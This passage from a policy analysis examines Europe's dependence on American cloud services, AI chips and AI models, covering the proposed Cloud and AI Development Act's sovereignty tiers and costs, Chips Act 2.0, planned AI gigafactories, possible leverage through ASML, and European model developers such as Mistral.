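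A European provider such as Scaleway or OVHcloud could aim for level 3 if it obtained the security certificate and documented its software well enough. Level 4 is harder. The Commission knows of only "emerging" European offers with full control over their software, and only for certain kinds of service. European clouds also use a lot of open-source software whose main developers work for American companies, which a strict auditor might count as foreign control.

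American owners could enter level 3 only if the European Commission approved the United States as an associated country. Its conditions rule out any country that can make a provider disrupt its service or can impede the supply of advanced technology. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 makes it hard to argue that the United States qualifies.

### How much would be out of American reach

Public bodies would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1. Each government would then identify the activities that matter for public order, in fields such as defence, justice, energy and health, and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too lax. Public bodies could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

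The impact assessment estimates that 70% of public uses need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. US-owned companies could in principle compete for about 90%, but for level 2 they would first have to convince the auditors that they qualify. They can be reasonably sure of access only to the 70% at level 1.

These percentages rest on little evidence. The Commission spoke to three public authorities, which represent about 200 of the roughly 6,400 critical public bodies in the EU. It also drew on French experience, in which about 10% of public uses need more protection than SecNumCloud was designed to give, and SecNumCloud was meant to cover between a fifth and a quarter of the rest, or about 20% of the total. In its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, asked for a better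 discussion of whether the percentages are representative. The Board had rejected the Commission's document twice before approving it in May 2026.

The percentages also don't account for the size of each use or the effect of many failing at once. In the Commission's example of an imaginary public water company, water monitoring and early-warning systems would need level 2 or higher, while payroll, billing and stock management could stay at level 1. If the US government cut off the provider, the water would still flow, but the company could not pay its staff or send bills. One company could manage for a few weeks, but the same failure at thousands of public bodies would be a national emergency.

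Private companies would have no comparable duty, even if they ran hospitals or power grids. Companies that EU cybersecurity law classes as essential may choose to assess their own cloud risks, and the Commission could later require them to do so in particular sectors, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

### The 30% target

The Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the European cloud market by 2035, twice their present share. Without CADA, it projects that their share would fall to 10% by 2036 in a pessimistic scenario, because hyperscalers would invest heavily in AI and customers would remain locked in. The share would stay at 15% if rising interest in sovereignty only offset lock-in and hyperscalers' bundle discounts. It would reach 17% if existing EU law made switching easy and clearer security standards increased trust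 in European providers.

Even the optimistic scenario adds only two percentage points, so CADA would have to account for most of the other thirteen. It is hard to see how it could, because only levels 3 and 4 are closed to US-owned companies. Those levels cover a tenth of public uses, and the market also includes private customers, so most of the growth would have to come from customers who remained free to choose an American provider. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to justify the target better, and later listed the assumed gains in market share among the arbitrary assumptions that seemed to drive the results.

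The revenue figures for the three scenarios also contain an error. In the 15% scenario, European providers earn €564 billion between 2025 and 2036 and their foreign competitors earn €31,956 billion, which would give the Europeans less than 2% of the market. Dividing the foreign figure by ten gives the Europeans the expected 15%.

### Costs and savings

The Commission estimates that moving a small application from one cloud to another costs €20,000 to €50,000, and a large one about €500,000. A mid-sized municipality with 60 systems to move would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years, and a large ministry would pay €16.6 million to €18.6 million. The move costs about the same whether or not the new cloud is sovereign. Running costs may not differ much either, because in real tenders the Commission saw in confidence, prices for the same level of sovereign service varied only between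 12% more and 10% less.

The Commission expects the measures on cloud dependence to cost all public authorities together €4 billion to €18 billion over ten years and to save them €21 billion to €61 billion. Most of the cost, €3 billion to €15 billion, is for moving a limited set of critical applications to levels 3 and 4. By a crude calculation, the total would be €30 billion to €38 billion if each of the 6,400 bodies had the same bill as the municipality. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which applications one assumes will move.

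The estimated savings are less convincing than the estimated costs. A large part of them comes from joint purchasing, through which public bodies would buy 2% of their cloud and AI services at first and 20% after ten years. The Commission assumes that this would lower prices by 10% in the first year and by 20% to 40% by the end of that period. Governments could also get such discounts by buying American services together, so the discounts are not a benefit of sovereignty. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board called the ratio of benefits to costs in the first version of the Commission's assessment "not plausible", and thought the second version still overestimated the benefits.

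The timetable may raise the costs further. Under Article 29 of the proposal, a government has 12 months to complete any move that its risk assessment requires, although the impact assessment states that CADA would not oblige any authority to move an existing service. The Commission spread the ministry's costs over five years. In one of its real examples, moving a single application with a very large database took four and a half person-years of work. Unless the deadline changes, governments will have a reason to conclude that few of their systems need to move.

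### Whether European providers can qualify

CISPE, a trade association of cloud infrastructure providers in Europe, objects that most independent European providers could not meet the conditions. If so, the sensitive contracts under CADA would go to a few large European companies or to joint ventures built on American software.

The Commission is more optimistic. It expects European companies to satisfy the ownership rules easily, and sees the security certificate and the control of software as the main difficulties. Small companies could declare that they meet level 1 without waiting for an authority to approve them, and a company that passed one audit could bid for public contracts in all 27 member states. The Commission also argues that its €180 million purchase of sovereign cloud services proved that graded criteria work. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report*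 (2026) adds that cloud providers welcomed the audits as a way to end sovereignty-washing. But the companies that win a Commission tender are likely to be among the strongest in Europe, so their success does not answer an objection about other providers. The Board had also asked which sovereign services European providers cannot yet offer, since a public buyer needs more than storage and servers.

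Parliament and the Council can still change all of this. In 2025, Parliament called for a law that would promote European providers. That December, the Council asked for common criteria for "highly critical use cases", which suggests a narrower ambition. They and the Commission have agreed to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. The Commission therefore expects the law to take effect in early 2029, and governments would then have a year to complete their first risk assessments. For the rest of this decade, public bodies that leave American providers will mostly do so on their own initiative.

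### Leaving Microsoft

Some public bodies have started with office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to move about 30,000 workplaces from Microsoft's programs to open-source ones, whose code anyone may inspect, change and run. In October 2025 it finished transferring more than 40,000 mailboxes containing over 100 million emails and calendar entries. By December nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Word and Excel. The state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against €9 million in one-off spending that year.

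The move did not go smoothly. Staff, including judges, complained of outages and delayed emails, and the minister responsible admitted mistakes. Many of the workplaces that had not switched depended on specialist programs that work only with Microsoft's software. Replacing these programs is slower and more expensive than replacing a word processor, because the state has to either persuade each supplier to adapt its product or find an alternative.

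From 2004, Munich moved about 15,000 city computers to LiMux, its own version of the open-source operating system Linux, and claimed to have saved more than €10 million. But employees complained about incompatible documents and awkward software, and some departments never gave up Windows. In 2017 the city council voted to return to Microsoft, at an expected cost of about €50 million. Schleswig-Holstein is proceeding more cautiously, replacing email and office programs before Windows.

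## Whether Europe can do without US chips and AI models

Europe cannot replace American AI chips this decade, and no European company has an AI model as good as the best American ones. Losing access to the American models would do less harm than losing access to the chips, because Europeans could run capable open-weight models on chips they already own.

### Why Nvidia is hard to replace

Several companies can design processors that do what Nvidia's do. Nvidia's advantage lies partly in CUDA, the software platform that programmers have used since 2007 to run general calculations on its chips. AI developers have spent years building code and tools on CUDA. A company that switches to another chip has to adapt its code, test it again and often accept slower performance while engineers tune the code. Popular programming tools handle some of this work, so a finished model may run on a rival chip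 with few changes, but switching is harder when training a new model on thousands of chips.

Training also depends on fast networking, because the chips constantly exchange results and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells processors, switches and cables as one system. Google and Amazon have built rival systems for their own data centres, but a European customer that switched to them would still depend on an American supplier and be subject to American export controls.

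A European company with a good chip design and plenty of money would still have to queue behind Nvidia to get it made. Taiwan's TSMC produces nearly all the leading accelerators, and its most advanced factories are full. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief for ICLE (Barczentewicz, 2026), cites estimates that AI will take about 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in 2026 and 86% in 2027. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations of chip.) New lines need specialised cleanrooms, which take years to build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that accelerators need, and large customers have already reserved much of it.

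### European designs and Chips Act 2.0

Only a few European start-ups design AI chips, according to a senior Commission official cited in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe's Semiconductor Strategy* (Brans, 2026). Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France focus on chips that run trained models. SiPearl, also French, has designed a general-purpose processor for supercomputers that works alongside accelerators but does not replace them. The EU and several governments are also funding DARE, a €240 million project to develop processors based on RISC-V, an open standard.

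Europe could sensibly start with chips for running models. Running models needs less networking than training them, and if the US cut off supplies, Europe would need to keep existing services going before it trained new models. But VSORA and SiPearl rely on TSMC to make their chips, and European designers generally use software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. The US government restricted sales of such software to China for several weeks in 2025.

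The European Commission proposed its *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) on the same day as CADA. In the proposal's memorandum, it admits that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. It mainly proposes a factory that would combine leading-edge production with advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one component. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) puts the factory's cost at €30 billion and its technology at 3 nanometres, which TSMC began producing in volume at the end of 2022. Europe would therefore reach that generation at least seven years after TSMC. Such chips could still run a hospital's or a ministry's AI systems, but they would not compete with Nvidia's best.

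The first Chips Act mainly subsidised supply. The new proposal is also meant to create demand, for instance by letting public buyers of critical infrastructure consider security of supply as well as price. This addresses a real problem, since an expensive factory soon closes without orders. However, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*, the Commission has not said how much EU money it would provide, and its head of microelectronics expects money to be scarcer than under the first Act. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

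### Gigafactories with American chips

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The total of 600,000 is a fifth of what companies had in mind when they first expressed interest, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

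The headline budget for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public. Only about €1 billion of EU money is committed so far, and member states must at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), authorities would commit the public money to buying computing time once a site was running, so private investors would have to finance construction first. For comparison, Shamir notes that Anthropic agreed in May to spend $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, on capacity from one competitor's data centre.

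No gigafactory exists yet, and the Commission has not chosen any bidders. It has moved the bidding deadline for the three larger sites from 12 November to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The deadline for the four smaller sites is now 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that nobody had bid, but that was three weeks before the original deadline, and large consortia often submit at the last moment. The winners would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating, so the first site will probably not open before the second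 half of 2028.

The chips will mostly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the tender's winners obtain hardware, although consortia may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups. In its 2025 trade deal with Washington, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, though CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* describes this pledge as aspirational. Some of the customers may also be American, because the tender lets hyperscalers serve as large early customers. The services they run at the sites may fall outside the sovereignty conditions.

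Gigafactories would still make Europe safer in one respect, because their installed chips would keep running in Europe under European operators after an export ban. This benefit depends on who has the right to use the chips. A site that had rented most of its capacity to Microsoft would be of little immediate help to a European hospital that had lost its AI service.

### Withholding ASML's machines

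Some Europeans would rather deter a US cut-off than prepare for one, and their preferred source of leverage is ASML. This Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs these machines to make Nvidia's accelerators, which American AI companies need in steady supply. The Dutch government already licenses exports of the machines. They argue that if the US government cut Europe off from cloud services or AI models, the Dutch government could stop the exports, and American companies would press their own government to back down.

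ASML's own dependence on America, the usual objection, gives Washington less protection than it seems to. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes key parts of the light source in San Diego, and US export rules can cover foreign-made machines that contain enough American technology. Washington could forbid ASML to sell to a customer or stop the parts from leaving California, but neither step would deliver a machine to TSMC, and punishing ASML this way would worsen the shortage Washington wanted to end. American parts would matter more if Europe withheld machines from some customers and kept selling to others, because the United States could then stop the remaining sales.

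Timing is a more serious weakness. Factories would keep using the machines they have, so a ban on new ones would slow the growth of chip production over a year or more, whereas a European ministry cut off from its cloud would be in trouble the same day. ASML could act faster by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, since the machines need constant maintenance. Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that the company could disable them remotely. But either step would be far more hostile than a ban on new machines, and would first affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which had no part in the dispute.

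Restricting ASML's exports would also hurt Europe. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, and European companies buy the chips that its customers make. Chipmakers would have a strong reason to fund a rival technology, and ASML could permanently lose its monopoly. The EU could not simply order the restrictions, because export licences are a national matter, though its 2023 anti-coercion law allows joint export restrictions if enough member states agree.

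So far the US has put pressure on Europe over ASML's chipmaking machines, rather than the reverse. The Netherlands has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. In 2026 the EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for chips and AI, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). A European threat to withhold the machines could be credible if Washington tried to shut down Europe's digital economy for months. It would not be credible in a dispute like the one in June 2026, which lasted 18 days.

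### Hosting American AI

Shamir suggests that Europe could gain a gentler form of leverage by hosting so much American computing that a cut-off would hurt the United States too, an approach ICLE also favours. American AI companies are so short of computing power that Anthropic limited its paying customers' use at peak hours in March 2026. If Europe quickly built data centres and power supplies and rented capacity to these companies, they would need Europe for their daily business as well as for its customers. Shamir compares this with Nvidia, which for a time got permission to sell chips to China because the market was so important.

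In an unsigned comment beneath Shamir's article, a reader objects that control depends on where a company is legally based, wherever its servers are. The June order bound Anthropic because it is an American company, and even applied to foreigners inside American laboratories. The reader argues that "Europe could host every node" of a giant data centre and Washington could still switch it off. The reader adds that China's importance as a market delayed the chip controls but did not prevent them.

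Hosting would not limit Washington's legal power. Shamir's argument is about whether Washington would use that power, and a large European share of the industry's computing could affect that. The share would have to be large because a company with only a twentieth of its capacity in Europe could move the work elsewhere. Europe also has high energy prices and slow planning, and Barczentewicz estimates that connecting a data centre to power takes years longer in the Netherlands than in Texas. Hosting is therefore a poor reason for Europe to build data centres, though it is a reasonable by-product of building ones it wants anyway.

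### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenEuroLLM

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's strongest AI developer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which ASML provided €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. Its other investors include the French state bank Bpifrance and the American firms Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst. Mistral trained its open-weight model Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips.

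Mistral's open models are behind both the American leaders and the best open-weight model. When Mistral's Large 3 came out in December 2025, it ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. In early December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the firm's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka.

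Germany's Aleph Alpha no longer competes at that level. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, led by the German innovation park Ipai, Bosch's venture-capital arm and the retail group Schwarz, though much of this was research money and orders rather than investment in shares. A year later it turned from building ever larger models to helping companies and public authorities use AI. In 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Shamir presents the merger as an example of cooperation between middle powers, and it slightly reduces both companies' dependence on American partners. But Cohere's investors include Nvidia and AMD, and Aleph Alpha trained its models on Nvidia chips.

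OpenEuroLLM, a research project of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, aims to publish open models that work in all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. Anthropic would spend the whole budget in less than two days under its contract for rented capacity. The project can improve AI in languages such as Estonian and Maltese, which American companies have little commercial reason to support well, but it cannot produce a frontier model. The project trains its models on European public supercomputers, which use AMD and Nvidia accelerators, and one of its leaders comes from Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that AMD bought in 2024.

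Mistral is the only one of the three that could plausibly approach the frontier. Because it is not American, an order to American AI companies would not apply to it, and customers can run its open models without permission. An embargo on chips would leave those models working but make it very hard to train their successors.

### The "CERN for AI"

CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories founded in 2018 as CLAIRE, proposed a public institution to close the gap: a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would have a central campus, large computing facilities and researchers from across the continent. It could buy equipment that no single university can afford, and publish what it learned.

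The cost depends on how close to the frontier the project aims. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in January 2025 that its own plan of the same name would need €30 billion to €35 billion in the first three years. That is as much as the whole gigafactory programme, and nearly all of it would have to come from governments or companies willing to share the results.

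Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used CERN's name for a different kind of institution. In February 2025 the Commission described its gigafactory plan as a partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". CERN is a public laboratory, but gigafactory users would buy computing time from a private consortium. The Commission's closest equivalent for scientists is RAISE, a pilot scheme that pools computing power, data and funding for research. It started in November 2025 with €107 million.

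### Building a frontier model or adopting one

Shamir wants Europe to develop its own frontier models and chips, even though success looks unlikely, and to work with American companies in the meantime. Shamir argues that governments and companies need the most capable models to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and that industries limited to second-rate AI would fall behind in productivity. American companies supply such models today, but the June order showed that they may have to stop within hours.

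The objection is partly about money. By Shamir's own figures, Meta will invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still do not match OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Europe could spend several times what it has promised and still end up with a model few people choose to use.

Barczentewicz would rather have Europeans use the best models available and direct public effort to power, permits and capital markets. He cites an estimate that users gain five to ten times what they pay for the most capable models. Writing before the Commission published CADA, he feared rules that would keep European businesses from using American models. The proposal contains no such ban, so businesses can follow his advice, but that leaves open what they would do if access ended.

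Open-weight models are the usual answer, since no foreign government can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. Shamir says the best ones are only months behind the frontier and thinks most work in the European economy does not need the very best. Barczentewicz replies that the gap is widening, and points to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to more than $44 billion within a few months. This shows that customers will pay a great deal for the leading model, but not that the alternatives have become less useful. A company that had lost its American supplier would be choosing between those alternatives and no model at all.

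A fallback model works only if its users have prepared for the switch. They need enough accelerators, staff who can operate the model, and tests showing that their software works with it. A bank that first downloaded Kimi on the day of a cut-off would face weeks of work, as would its competitors, and they would all be looking for the same scarce chips. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, users would also have to check them for hidden flaws and political bias, and could not count on Chinese companies to keep releasing them. This is partly why Mistral is worth supporting, even if it never catches up with Anthropic.

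A few months' lag behind the best American models hardly matters to a company that summarises contracts. Cyber defence is the exception, because attackers with a newer model could already find flaws that a defending agency's older model may miss. For that work Europe needs either dependable access to American frontier models or a comparable model of its own, and it currently has neither.

The Commission now puts much of its emphasis on using AI in industry. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion for adoption in fields such as health care, energy and manufacturing, roughly what the EU has firmly committed to the gigafactories. European factories and hospitals have specialised data and expertise that American laboratories lack, so building specialised applications is more promising than building another general chatbot. But if these applications work with only one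 American model, successful adoption will deepen Europe's dependence on the US. Shamir observes that Europe has not yet built American AI into its essential services, but that will soon change.

### Britain and France

Britain has chosen to attract American AI companies. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology firms promised to invest £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. But the US government suspended the accompanying technology agreement that December as part of a wider trade dispute, and in April 2026 OpenAI paused its British data-centre project, Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation. Google has opened a large data centre north of London. Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

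France talks more about independence, though it too relies on foreign money. Most of the €109 billion in AI investment that President Macron announced in February 2025 was to come from abroad, including up to €70 billion from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Mistral has much less money behind it, most of it private. The French state invests in the company through Bpifrance and is also a customer, and the armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models. Mistral's new data centre would have more than twice as many accelerators as Isambard-AI, but Barczentewicz reports that the consultancy SemiAnalysis listed Mistral's capacity as unavailable when it ranked AI clouds in April 2026.

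Neither Britain nor France has built anything close to what its announcements suggest, and both buy their chips from Nvidia. They differ more in how much control they have over the models they use. Britain's AI Security Institute gets to test some American models early, which gives the government knowledge that most of Europe lacks, but this access did not win Britain an exemption in June. The French armed forces can run Mistral's models on their own machines whatever Washington decides. However, those models are weaker than the American ones, and France still needs American chips to improve them.
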